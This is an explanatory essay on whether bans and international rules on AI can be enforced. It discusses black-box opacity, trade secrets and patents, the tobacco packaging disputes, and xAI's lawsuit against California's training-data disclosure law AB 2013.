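# Can bans and international rules on AI be enforced? Black-box systems, patents, trade secrets and widespread copies

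## What enforcing a ban requires, and the three obstacles

Governments have long banned dangerous products such as asbestos and leaded petrol, and some now ban certain kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) or are considering it. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether such bans can work, and sceptics name three obstacles. First, many AI models are black-box systems, meaning that an outsider can observe the inputs and outputs but cannot read the inner workings, either because the owner keeps them secret or because nobody can interpret them. Second, when the inner workings can be read, the law often protects them, mostly as trade secrets. Third, copies of capable models are already on computers in many countries, and no single government can reach them all.

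### The four steps of enforcement

To enforce a ban, an authority has to define what the ban prohibits, detect breaches, prove them and stop them. If any step fails, the ban binds only those who choose to obey it.

The European Union's AI Act forbids employers to use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. To enforce this ban, somebody has to decide whether software that scores a call-centre worker's voice for friendliness infers an emotion. Somebody, probably a worker or a labour inspector, also has to find out that the employer uses such software. The authority then needs evidence of what the software does, which the employer may not have and the vendor may not want to give. Finally, it needs a sanction strong enough to make the employer switch the software off and not replace it with a similar product.

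One early difficulty is defining AI. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, looked for a definition that a regulator could use and did not find one. The leading textbook offered eight. Definitions based on a hard task become outdated once a computer masters the task, as happened with chess. Definitions based on goals cover too much, since even a simple stamping machine has a goal in some sense. A definition based on rational action would cover harmless chess programs and miss erratic programs that might be dangerous. Scherer settled for defining AI as machines that do things for which a human would need intelligence, which he admitted was circular. He added that imprecise terms are common in law. Most bans also do not have to define AI as a whole. The rule on workers' emotions, for example, has to define what an emotion is and what counts as inferring one, which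 is a narrower task.

Stopping a breach is simplest when one known body runs one system. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024), a paper on trade secrets and AI, describes a case in Arkansas, where a state department replaced nurses' assessments for home care with an algorithm. Disabled residents lost 43 percent of their care on average. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued in 2016 and won an injunction against using the system until the department could justify its decisions. The court could direct its order at one known defendant, which would not be possible if thousands of anonymous people were running a program at home.

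### Bans on uses, on products and on development

Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) observed in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that policymakers increasingly want to regulate AI as a technology and not only in its particular applications. That shift matters for enforcement because "ban" covers three different prohibitions.

A ban on a use leaves the software legal and forbids certain acts with it. The European rule on workers' emotions works largely this way for employers. A ban on a product forbids anyone to sell or offer it, whatever the buyer intends. An example would be a law against marketing apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into nudes, which a seller would break even if no customer ever opened the app. A ban on development forbids making the thing at all. An example would be a treaty that forbids training a model with more than a set amount of compute (processing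 power), which a laboratory could breach without ever having a product or a customer.

Whom an authority has to watch depends on whether the ban covers use, sale or development. There may be millions of users, who mostly act in private. Sellers are easier to find because they have to advertise to attract customers. Developers can work in private, but their number depends on the cost of the work, which is very high for the most capable models.

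### Why reading the weights does not reveal the behaviour

Inspectors can open up most products if they doubt what the maker says. An AI model can be opened too, in the sense that there is a file to look at. The file contains the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the file can run the model.

A language model first turns a piece of text into numbers. Each of its artificial neurons then multiplies the numbers it receives (x) by its weights (w), adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function f:

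output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The outputs of one layer of neurons become the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives a probability for every fragment of text that might come next. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them in many small steps to improve the model's predictions. A large model has many billions of weights, and no engineer chose any of them by hand.

An inspector reading an ordinary program might find a line that refuses a loan to anyone from a certain postcode. A file of weights has no such line, because whatever the model has learned about postcodes is spread over many numbers that each also affect other behaviour. The inspector generally has to run the model on an input to learn how it responds, and there are too many possible inputs to try them all. Interpretability researchers, who try to trace these computations, can link some parts of a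 model to particular behaviours, but they cannot yet work out from the weights everything the model will do.

Scherer compares AI with cars. A car has about 30,000 parts, but its designers, the makers of the parts and ordinary mechanics all understand how those parts work together. Tschider (2021) uses the phrase "dynamic inscrutability" for AI in *Beyond the "Black Box"*. Even the creators of a complex algorithm cannot easily explain it, and because the algorithm keeps learning, any explanation would soon be out of date. The point about continued learning fits systems that learn while in use, but it fits most current language models less well. Their weights normally stay fixed between releases, so an inspector at least has a stable object to examine.

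Companies can also lose track of what their systems do for more ordinary reasons. Kilic cites a 2021 internal Facebook memo in which staff admitted that they could not confidently promise to keep certain kinds of data from being used for certain purposes, although regulators expected such promises. The memo was about how data moved through the company's systems, not about model weights, but it describes a firm that could not have certified its own compliance.

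### Three forms of opacity, and what a court order can do

These examples mix several kinds of ignorance. Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is a lack of technical literacy, where the information is available but the people affected cannot understand it. The third comes from how machine learning algorithms work and the scale at which they have to run to be useful.

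A dispute in Idaho shows that a court can remove some of these obstacles more easily than others. In 2011 the state introduced a new method for setting the home-care budgets of people with developmental and intellectual disabilities under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Many of them had their hours of care cut by 20 to 30 percent. When they asked how the state had calculated the figures, officials said the formula was a trade secret. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued, and within a couple of weeks they had a court order to release it. The formula was an Excel spreadsheet that worked out each person's budget in hidden cells. A federal appeals court upheld an injunction in the case in 2015, and the district court struck the formula down in March 2016, according to the ACLU of Idaho's account of *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

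The order ended the secrecy almost at once, but it did not explain what the spreadsheet meant. According to Kilic, analyzing the system took months of work, three experts and more than $40,000, and a settlement took another 2,000 hours of legal work after the ruling. The experts found that the state had written the formulas itself without properly validating them. Overcoming the lack of technical literacy took expertise and money, so a poorer plaintiff might have won the same order and been unable to use it. The secrecy also returned when the department later bought a new system from an outside vendor and again invoked trade secrets, this time to withhold the manual.

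The complexity of machine learning played no part in Idaho, because anyone who knows spreadsheets can read a spreadsheet formula. If the state had used a large neural network instead, the same order would have produced a file of weights, and the same three experts could not have worked out from it why one man's budget had fallen by a quarter. A court can make a party hand over what it has, but not an explanation that nobody has, so deliberate secrecy is the only one of Burrell's three forms of opacity that a court order can remove.

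### Patents, copyright and trade secrets

A court can override secrecy only where the law allows it, which makes intellectual property relevant. *What is Intellectual Property?* (2020), published by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, defines intellectual property as creations of the mind, from inventions and literary works to names and images used in commerce. Three kinds matter for AI.

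A patent is a time-limited right to stop others from using an invention. The state grants this right in return for publication of how the invention works. It applies even to someone who later invents the same thing independently.

Copyright lets the author of a text, picture or piece of source code control who may copy it. It needs no registration, and it covers the author's expression but not the underlying idea.

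A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects only as long as its owner keeps it secret. According to WIPO's trade-secrets guide, the value must come from the secrecy, and the owner must take reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Protection requires no registration and has no time limit, but a competitor who independently works out the same thing may use it, or end the protection by publishing it.

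Pooley (2013) pointed out in *Trade Secrets* that businesses of all kinds rely on secrecy more than on any other form of protection. AI developers have further reasons to rely on it, which Musser (2026) sets out for the United States in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*. Copyright requires a human author, but model weights come out of a mathematical process. A patent requires an invention that is specific enough to define in an application and is more than an abstract idea, and the description of a new algorithm or model architecture may count as only an abstract idea. In any case, much of the progress in AI comes from better-chosen data, more computing, good management and accumulated know-how. Trade secret law can protect all of these and the resulting weights.

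This choice gives developers a reason to resist inspection and even modest demands for disclosure, because publication destroys a trade secret for good, whereas a patent has to be published. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Musser adds that disclosure is a security risk, because someone who knows how a developer gathers its data can plant manipulated material online for the next model to learn from.

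Claims of secrecy are also easy to make. Kilic argues that companies often label information as proprietary when it would fail the legal test. She reports that companies in Texas claimed trade secret or proprietary protection 10,120 times in filings on 12,140 instances of fracking. An outsider who doubts such a claim has to litigate to learn whether it is valid. Tschider notes that with AI the legal and technical obstacles can also reinforce each other, because an algorithm that its own makers cannot explain is secret by its nature, even without a legal claim.

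### The sceptical argument

Put together, the obstacles yield an argument against bans on AI in general:

1. To enforce a ban on an AI system, an authority must inspect the system.
2. Nobody can interpret the internals of a modern AI model.
3. The law protects what an inspector could read, such as source code and training data.
4. Copies are everywhere, so action against one holder leaves the others untouched.
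5. Therefore bans on AI fail.

The claims about interpretation and legal protection concern how hard it is to detect and prove a breach. The claim about copies concerns how hard it is to stop one, and copies would still be an obstacle to enforcement even if every model were fully interpretable. The conclusion does not distinguish between uses, products and development.

Scherer's article is an early statement of much of this. Twentieth-century hazards such as nuclear technology and industrial pollution needed large plants, large budgets and people on site, so regulators had little difficulty finding out who was creating a risk and where. AI research lacked those features, he argued. He called it discreet because a person with a computer and an internet connection can contribute from a dorm room, and diffuse because the contributors to one project may live on different continents. He also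 called it discrete, because people may build the components at different times without knowing what others will build with them, and opaque, because the inner workings may be secret and hard to reverse-engineer. One of his examples was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code to which nine users in at least four countries made nineteen changes on a single day in April 2015.

Scherer therefore worried that a national rule would accomplish little, because firms could move the work abroad and many stood to gain enough to do so. He quoted the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in the early 1990s that forbidding human-level AI "merely assures that someone else will get them first". IEET's *Is effective regulation of AI possible?*, a commentary on the article, sorts the sceptics' case into three arguments: AI is hard to define, hard to regulate after it has done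 harm, and hard to regulate beforehand. Scherer still thought that effective regulation should be possible, partly because large, highly visible companies were already doing much of the work on AI.

Scherer's premise about copies has changed most since he wrote. He was thinking of people who build AI systems in scattered places, but today someone who wants to evade a ban often does not need to build a system. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let users send requests, but these hosted models can still be imitated. Musser describes distillation, in which a third party collects a model's answers and trains a smaller model on them until it reproduces the behaviour, at a fraction of the original cost. This requires access to the model and enough compute to train on its answers, but not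 leaked or stolen weights.

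## Does a patent protect a product from being banned? Lamp oil and cigarette packets

Companies that oppose a ban sometimes argue that the state gave them rights in their product and cannot then stop them from selling it. If that argument worked for patents, a company could protect a dangerous AI product from a ban by patenting part of it. American courts dealt with the argument in a nineteenth-century case about lamp oil.

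### The Aurora oil case

In 1867 the United States granted Henry Dewitt a patent for an improved lamp oil known as Aurora oil. The patent later passed to a seller named Patterson. In 1874 Kentucky passed a law that required state inspectors to test lamp oils before anyone sold them. If an oil ignited below 130 degrees Fahrenheit (54 °C), the inspector branded the cask "unsafe for illuminating purposes", and selling it became an offence. Patterson sold Aurora oil that had been branded unsafe, and a Kentucky court fined her $250.

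Both sides agreed at the trial that no mixture described in the patent could pass the test, so the law amounted to a complete ban on the product in Kentucky. Patterson argued that her patent gave her the right to sell the oil anywhere in the United States and that no state could take that right away. The case reached the Supreme Court in its October 1878 term, and she lost.

In the US Supreme Court's *Patterson v. Kentucky*, Justice Harlan separated the right in a discovery from the right in the physical thing made with it, just as the copyright in a map is separate property from the plate used to print it. The patent let Patterson stop competitors from using the discovery, but her right to sell the oil "was not derived from the letters-patent". That right existed before the patent, unless a valid local law forbade the sale. Kentucky could therefore restrict this oil like any other property.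 Harlan also quoted a Delaware court that had rejected a similar claim about a patented lottery scheme. By the same logic, that court reasoned, someone who patented a weapon could kill people with it and cite the patent as a defence.

Harlan wrote in the ruling that the court would still protect federal rights from state laws that attacked them under the guise of regulation. He upheld Kentucky's law because it was made in good faith and directly connected to protecting life and property. He also relied partly on American federalism, which left the safety of goods inside a state to that state. The opinion does not settle what happens when the same legislature grants patents and bans the patented product.

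The patent described how Dewitt made his oil, but the Kentucky inspector did not need to know that. He only had to measure the temperature at which the oil caught fire, because that was the legal test.

### Why an exclusive right to sell is not a permission

A patent lets its owner stop everyone else from making, using or selling an invention. The wording of American patents of the time, an "exclusive right" to make, use and sell the invention, sounds more like a permission. Suppose one company has a patent on a lamp and an engineer patents a better wick for it. The engineer can stop the company from using the wick, but can't sell the lamp with the wick inside unless the company agrees. Both patents are valid, but neither gives its owner a right to sell the improved lamp.

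Later lawyers and judges followed this reading. The US government's *Brief for the United States* (1914) cited Harlan's opinion and an older one by Chief Justice Taney, who had written that a patent consists entirely of the right to exclude others. In *In re Brosnahan*, a federal court imagined an inventor who patents a cheap way of making liquor. The court reasoned that patent law only protects the inventor against competitors and does not allow the inventor to defy a state's laws against alcohol.

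International treaties rest on the same distinction. Under Article 4quater of the *Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property*, a country may not refuse or invalidate a patent because the sale of the patented product is "subject to restrictions or limitations resulting from the domestic law". WIPO's *Summary of the Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property (1883)* lists this among the rules that all member countries must follow. The rule would make no sense unless a country could grant a patent on a product and forbid its sale at the same time. For example, it helps a drug company that applies for a patent years before the health regulator decides whether to allow the drug.

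Article 27.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, lets a country refuse a patent if it has to prevent the commercial exploitation of the invention to protect "ordre public or morality", including to protect human, animal or plant life or health or to avoid serious harm to the environment. But a country may not refuse the patent "merely because the exploitation is prohibited by their law".

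A government can therefore ban an AI product without first challenging the patent on it. A company might patent a method of inferring emotions from workers' voices, and the European Union could still forbid employers to use it. The company would keep its patent and could enforce it against competitors wherever the method remained legal, including in Europe for the medical and safety uses that the AI Act allows.

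### Cigarette packets in Uruguay and Australia

Tobacco companies have tried a similar argument with trademarks, the names, logos and designs that identify a company's goods. In 2008 and 2009 Uruguay adopted two rules on cigarette packets. The first allowed only one version of each brand, because the government thought the different versions misled smokers into believing some were safer. Philip Morris's subsidiary in Uruguay had to withdraw seven of its thirteen versions as a result. The second rule raised the size of health warnings from 50 to 80 percent of the front and back of the packet.

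In February 2010, three Philip Morris companies filed a claim against Uruguay under its investment treaty with Switzerland. Such treaties let foreign investors sue a state before a panel of arbitrators. The companies argued, among other things, that Uruguay had expropriated their trademarks. They wanted it to withdraw the rules and pay damages, or otherwise to pay at least US$22 million.

In the 2016 *Award* from ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, the arbitrators dismissed all the claims, with one of the three dissenting. They accepted that trademarks are property that a state could in principle expropriate, but held that the owner's exclusive right applies against other companies, not against the state as regulator. They reasoned that if scientists found that a food additive caused cancer, the government had to be able to stop its sale whatever trademark it carried.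 They found no expropriation because Uruguay had acted in good faith to protect public health, without discrimination and in proportion to its aim.

The arbitrators also relied on two earlier cases in which governments had banned a product outright. Methanex lost its claim for compensation over California's ban on MTBE, a fuel additive, and Chemtura lost its claim over Canada's ban on lindane, an insecticide.

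Australia went further than Uruguay. Since December 2012 it has banned logos, brand colours and images on all tobacco packaging, so buyers can tell packets apart only by the brand and product name, which appear in a standard typeface. Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Indonesia complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the law restricted trade more than necessary and unjustifiably burdened the use of trademarks. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Australia* (2018) noted that these countries had little or no tobacco trade with Australia, and that two of them were reportedly receiving legal and financial help from tobacco companies. The group campaigns against the industry, so it is not a neutral source.

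A WTO panel rejected the complaints in June 2018, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld that decision in June 2020. According to the WTO's case summary, *Australia – Tobacco Plain Packaging*, the Appellate Body agreed that neither TRIPS nor the Paris Convention gives a trademark owner "a positive right to use its trademark". It criticized how the panel handled some of the evidence but did not consider the errors serious enough to change the outcome.

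### What the governments paid to win

Uruguay won its case, which took more than six years. Philip Morris spent US$16.9 million on it and Uruguay US$10.3 million, so together they spent more than the damages at stake. The arbitrators ordered Philip Morris to pay US$7 million towards Uruguay's costs, which left Uruguay to pay about US$3.3 million.

Australia had to defend its law against three challenges. The McCabe Centre for Law and Cancer's *The Australia – Plain Packaging disputes at the WTO* (2021) reports that the High Court of Australia dismissed a constitutional case in 2012 and that an investment tribunal dismissed a claim by Philip Morris in 2015. The last dispute ended with a WTO ruling in 2020, more than ten years after the government announced the policy.

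In the investment case, Philip Morris wanted Australia to scrap the law or pay at least US$4.2 billion, according to Packaging News' *Plain packaging stoush comes to a bitter end*. The tribunal did not rule on trademarks, because it found that the company had abused the process by restructuring its business to gain the protection of a treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. Even so, Australia recovered only half of its A$23 million in legal costs, because it had spent much of the tribunal's time on an objection that failed. IAReporter's *Final costs details are released in Philip Morris v. Australia* reports that Australia was left to pay about A$12 million. Earlier disclosures put the cost of its defence at A$39 million, which may have included costs from the other challenges.

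The litigation did not stop Australia from enforcing the rules, which have applied to every packet sold there since December 2012, but it may have had more effect elsewhere. Sydney Business Insights' *A half-burnt cigarette* claims that the investment case deterred other countries from copying the law. This is plausible but hard to verify, because governments rarely admit that a lawsuit has deterred them. A small country that wants to ban a large AI company's product would have to consider the risk of a similar lawsuit, even if the ban were lawful.

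### How far the trademark rulings apply to patents

These rulings do not directly decide anything about patents, but their central argument is easier to make for patents than for trademarks. The arbitrators in the Uruguayan case noted that the Paris Convention has an express rule for patents, in Article 4quater, but none for trademarks. They therefore had to infer from more general principles that owning a trademark does not entitle a company to use it as it likes.

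A patent owner could, however, lose more from a ban than tobacco companies lost from the packaging rules. Those rules left cigarettes on sale, whereas a ban on a product can make its patent worthless in that country. Patents also usually expire after twenty years, so a long ban can last for a patent's whole life, while trademarks can be renewed indefinitely. Arbitrators might give weight to this when judging whether a ban is proportionate. The failed claims over MTBE and lindane suggest that it would probably not defeat a ban backed by sound evidence of danger.

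AI developers could bring similar claims under some investment treaties. The treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay covers patents and know-how as well as trademarks, and know-how is a large part of what an AI developer owns. In the United States, patents may have less constitutional protection than other property. Musser cites a 2006 appeals court ruling that patent owners cannot bring a constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents. In 2018 the Supreme Court described patents as "public franchises" that the executive branch can cancel in at least some circumstances. Trade secrets have stronger protection because in 1984 the Supreme Court recognized them as private property under the Constitution.

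Patents can also obstruct a ban if they cover the replacement for the banned product. This became an issue with substitutes for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### Inventions that cannot have a patent: atomic weapons

Congress abolished patents on atomic weapons. The *Act of August 1, 1946, Public Law No. 585* ruled out patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissionable material or for using it in a military weapon. The later version in the United States Code, *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports* (2010), covers only inventions useful solely in an atomic weapon. Both versions revoked existing patents and required just compensation for their owners.

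Many inventions have both military and civilian uses. An electronic switch, for example, might trigger a bomb or run a medical scanner. Under the United States Code, as published by WIPO, a patent on such an invention stays valid but gives its owner no rights over its use in atomic weapons. The owner of a patent on the switch could therefore sue a rival scanner maker but could not interfere with the weapons programme. The same part of the Code gives inventors 180 days to report relevant discoveries to the government. It also requires the patent office to notify the nuclear authorities of relevant applications and give them access.

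Refusing a patent on an invention does not ban it. Without a patent, nobody has a right to exclude others, so patent law lets more people use the invention. The exclusion from patenting keeps private owners from obstructing the state's own weapons work and avoids the publication that a patent requires. A government that refused patents on a dangerous type of AI model would not stop anyone from building it. The duty to report might be more useful because it would help the government detect such models, but only if developers obeyed it.

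### Describing a black-box invention

Model weights and new architectures are hard to patent, but a specialized chip or a method of using a trained model to control a particular machine is easier to patent. People in several countries can also patent inventions they made with the help of AI, but the AI system cannot be the inventor. Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal report that the authorities in the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany and Australia and the European Patent Office all rejected applications for inventions attributed to an AI system called DABUS, mainly because an inventor must be a human being.

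Article 29 of TRIPS requires patent applicants to describe an invention clearly and completely enough for an expert in the field to reproduce it. Others can then learn from the description immediately and use the invention freely when the patent expires. Patents are also less of an obstacle to regulators than the sceptics suppose, because the public can read whatever a patent properly describes.

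Bonadio and colleagues argue that black-box systems often make such a description impossible. The problem is smaller for some inventions than for others, because an inventor has to explain how to make and use the invention but not why it works. If a neural network suggests a new drug, a chemist can describe the molecule and how to make it, even if nobody knows how the network arrived at it.

The difficulty is greater when the trained network is part of the invention. The applicant can describe the network's architecture, training data and training procedure. But training starts from random numbers, so an expert who repeated the procedure would probably get different weights and might get different behaviour. Without the original data, the expert could not repeat the procedure at all.

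Bonadio and colleagues discuss a proposal for confidential deposits. The applicant would give the patent office the weights, a cleaned version of the training data or a copy of the system that examiners can run but not read. Examiners or outside auditors bound to secrecy could then check that the invention does what the application claims. The idea comes from patents on living things, where applicants deposit biological material if they cannot describe it well enough in words. Other researchers can normally obtain samples of that material after the office grants the patent. If an AI deposit stayed secret, the public would have to respect a monopoly without learning how the invention works.

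Another proposal uses cryptography. The applicant computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the model and its training data and records it publicly with a date. Any later change to the model would produce a different fingerprint. The applicant then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the model with this fingerprint produces the claimed results but does not reveal the weights or the data. Bonadio and colleagues suggest that this could satisfy the disclosure requirement. That seems doubtful, because an expert could not learn from such a proof how to build the model.

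They also discuss confidential audits of the developer's records and simple models that imitate the black box. For example, an expert could read a small decision tree that gives similar answers to a neural network. But the tree would only approximate the network, and it might go wrong in the unusual cases that matter most for safety.

A deposit might help enforce bans more than it would help patent law. An authority with a working copy could test it, and a fingerprint would show whether the company was selling the model it had deposited. A government could demand a deposit from anyone who sells an AI product, with or without a patent. If the duty applied only to patent applicants, developers could avoid it by relying on trade secrets. Bonadio and colleagues already worry that the difficulty of disclosure may push inventors towards secrecy.

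### Can patent owners forbid dangerous uses?

Since a patent is a right to exclude, its owner can also use it to forbid things that the law allows. The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, has done this with its patents on CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. In 2016 it licensed the seed company Monsanto to use CRISPR in crops, subject to conditions. Monsanto could not use it for gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population, or for sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new ones every year. It also could not use CRISPR in work on tobacco products for smoking. If a company breaks such conditions, the patent owner can end the licence and sue for infringement.

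This can work with a large company that does business openly and wants to keep its licence, but it does much less against someone who never asks for one. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, and it was a Chinese criminal court that sent him to prison the following year. A patent also applies only in the countries that granted it and ends when its term runs out. Until then, the owner has to discover the forbidden use and be willing to pay for a lawsuit. The owner can also drop the conditions at any time if a customer offers enough money.

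Patent licences would probably restrain AI even less. Developers protect much of their most valuable work as trade secrets, so patent owners have fewer patents to attach conditions to. A company that disliked the conditions could often use a different technique. People who run a copied model on their own computers have no reason to ask for a licence, and a patent owner has fewer ways to find them than the police do.

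## A company sues to keep its training data secret: X.AI v. Bonta

In the United States, a company that would lose a trade secret to a disclosure rule can challenge the rule under the Constitution. xAI, which makes the Grok models, did so on 29 December 2025. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing a law that requires developers to describe their training data publicly. The law does not ban anything, but regulators enforcing a ban may need similar information, and the lawsuit could affect what a state can demand.

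### What AB 2013 makes developers publish

California enacted Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The law covers systems released since January 2022 and applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies one and offers it to Californians, even for free.

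*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover. Developers must state each dataset's source or owner, how it serves the system's purpose, what types of data it contains and how many data points it has, though a range or estimate can be enough. They must say whether they bought or licensed the data, whether it contains personal information or material protected by intellectual property rights, and whether they cleaned or processed it. They must also give the dates of collection and first use, and say whether they used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

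A commentary on Mondaq points out that developers do not have to publish a model's weights, its architecture or the full contents of the datasets. They do not have to list individual works either, so an illustrator cannot look up whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. Systems used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence are exempt.

AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets. It also has no penalties of its own, so California would probably have to sue a developer under its general law against unfair competition. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance with AB 2013 and enforce it.

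### Taking, compelled speech and vagueness

In January 2026, xAI asked the federal district court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against the company until the court decided the case. To get one, xAI had to show, among other things, that it would probably win. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) rests on three constitutional claims.

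xAI's first claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. The company argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them are trade secrets. Its employees sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets they need for their work. Publication would destroy these secrets, and California offered no compensation.

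In its second claim, xAI argued that California was violating its First Amendment right not to speak by forcing it to make statements it would rather not make. It also argued that the exemptions for security, aircraft and defence systems favoured some viewpoints over others. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers this last argument weak because an exemption for a system's purpose does not obviously discriminate between opinions.

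xAI's third claim was that the law is too vague. A law has to give people fair notice of what it requires, but AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or explain how detailed a summary must be. xAI complained that it could not tell whether to write 100 words or 100 pages.

X.AI published a short summary of its training data just before the law took effect. It told the court that the summary revealed no trade secrets, but that California might find it insufficient and demand more. The dispute is therefore mainly about details that California has not yet asked for.

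### How a court decides whether a rule takes a trade secret

A court first has to decide whether the thing at stake is property. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property.

The court then asks whether the regulation destroys all economically beneficial use of the property. If it does, the regulation is a taking whatever its purpose, and the government has to pay. Musser calls this the total wipeout rule. It developed in disputes about land, where it would apply to a ban on every profitable use of a plot.

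If the owner keeps some value, the court applies a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978) and weighs three factors:

1. how much economic value the owner loses;
2. whether the rule upsets expectations that the owner reasonably relied on when investing;
3. the character of the government's action, for example whether it resembles an outright seizure or a general regulation for the public good.

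Musser notes that the third factor's meaning is often mysterious. The test also does not set the weight of each factor, so the outcome is hard to predict.

Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had to submit proprietary data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its products. The EPA wanted to use this data when it considered rival companies' products, which would save rivals the cost of producing their own data. For a certain period, the statute had guaranteed that such data would stay secret. The Supreme Court held that the EPA could not use data from that period for competitors without compensating the company that had submitted it. The guarantee mattered because it had given Monsanto a reasonable expectation of secrecy, which is the second *Penn Central* factor.

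The pesticide scheme nevertheless survived, because the Constitution lets the government take property if it pays for it, and the scheme included a way to pay. It sent companies to arbitration to determine what their data was worth, and they could go to court only as a last resort.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. The state had not provided any way to compensate the companies. Musser describes the case as the only one in which a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

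The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One applied the total wipeout rule, because a trade secret that everyone knows is no longer a trade secret. The other thought that this rule covered only land, but that the law still failed the *Penn Central* test. The disagreement matters for AI because, on the first judge's view, any law that makes a trade secret public is a taking, even if the information could save lives. The second judge's view leaves room for a strong enough public interest, which might justify disclosure without any payment.

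xAI argued both ways. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that the argument for an automatic taking will succeed. He knows of no trade secret case that anyone has won with it, and the first judge's view in *Reilly* did not command a majority. He also points out that California does not take possession of the secrets and imposes the duty only on companies that choose to do business there. He concedes that this second point is weaker for models released before the law existed, because their developers can no longer choose to stay out of the market.

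The *Penn Central* argument is more conventional. xAI said that it began building its models in early 2023, before anyone had introduced AB 2013, and that it could not have expected to lose its secrets. Hattingh replies that California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, and that a company in a new industry should expect regulation to follow. The reply seems fair for a summary of a few pages, but it would be weaker if California demanded a detailed recipe.

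The two sides also disagree about whether disclosure benefits the public. xAI argued that consumers care about how well a model performs and that only competitors could use information about its training data. Hattingh gives several reasons others might need it. If researchers know the dates of the data, they can tell where a model's answers may be outdated. If they know the sources, they can better judge whether the developer trained the model on the questions later used to test it, which would make its scores misleading. But he accepts that disclosure to a regulator might serve some of these purposes without making anything public.

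### Why the district court refused an injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request on 4 March 2026. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes his finding that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. But he found that xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading" did not show that the law would take any of the company's own secrets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes a similar criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

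In its motion, xAI gave the example of legal AI. It wrote that many developers might take court decisions from the courts' own websites, but some might gain an advantage by using less obvious sources, such as the legal website Justia or the Government Publishing Office. This may well be true of the industry, but a judge could not tell from this example which unusual sources xAI uses or what it would lose by naming them.

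A company in xAI's position has to describe its secret to prove that it has one, but courts can let it submit the evidence confidentially. xAI itself pointed out that other courts had issued protective orders for AI training data, so it could probably have shown the judge more than it did.

The other two claims also failed at this stage. Judge Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but not a likelihood. He found the evidence on vagueness not yet developed enough to show that xAI would probably win. He did not rule that AB 2013 is constitutional, and xAI could still win with better evidence.

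### The appeal and the hearing of 18 November 2026

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Much of the appeal concerns how strictly the court should examine a law that compels speech. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would need a compelling reason for the law and would have to show that it fits that reason closely. Under intermediate scrutiny, which Judge Bernal applied, the state needs a substantial interest and may not demand much more than that interest requires. A still more lenient test applies to some purely factual disclosures about products.

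According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI argued in its May 2026 brief that California had put forward only one interest in the lower court, "consumer curiosity", and that this was not enough. California defended its law in July as a rule about product information. In its brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state called facts that help consumers choose between AI models "classic commercial speech", which the Constitution protects less than political speech.

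A case about drug prices makes xAI's appeal harder. Since 2018, Oregon has required drug companies to report their costs and their reasons for price increases, and the industry's association, PhRMA, sued. The Ninth Circuit majority in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) treated these reports as commercial speech and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. It noted that Oregon would accept a short list of reasons, such as supply costs, research costs and investor return. It also distinguished an earlier ruling against a California law that required social media companies to state what they considered hate speech or disinformation. This part of the ruling helps California, because a list of data sources resembles a list of costs more than a definition of hate speech.

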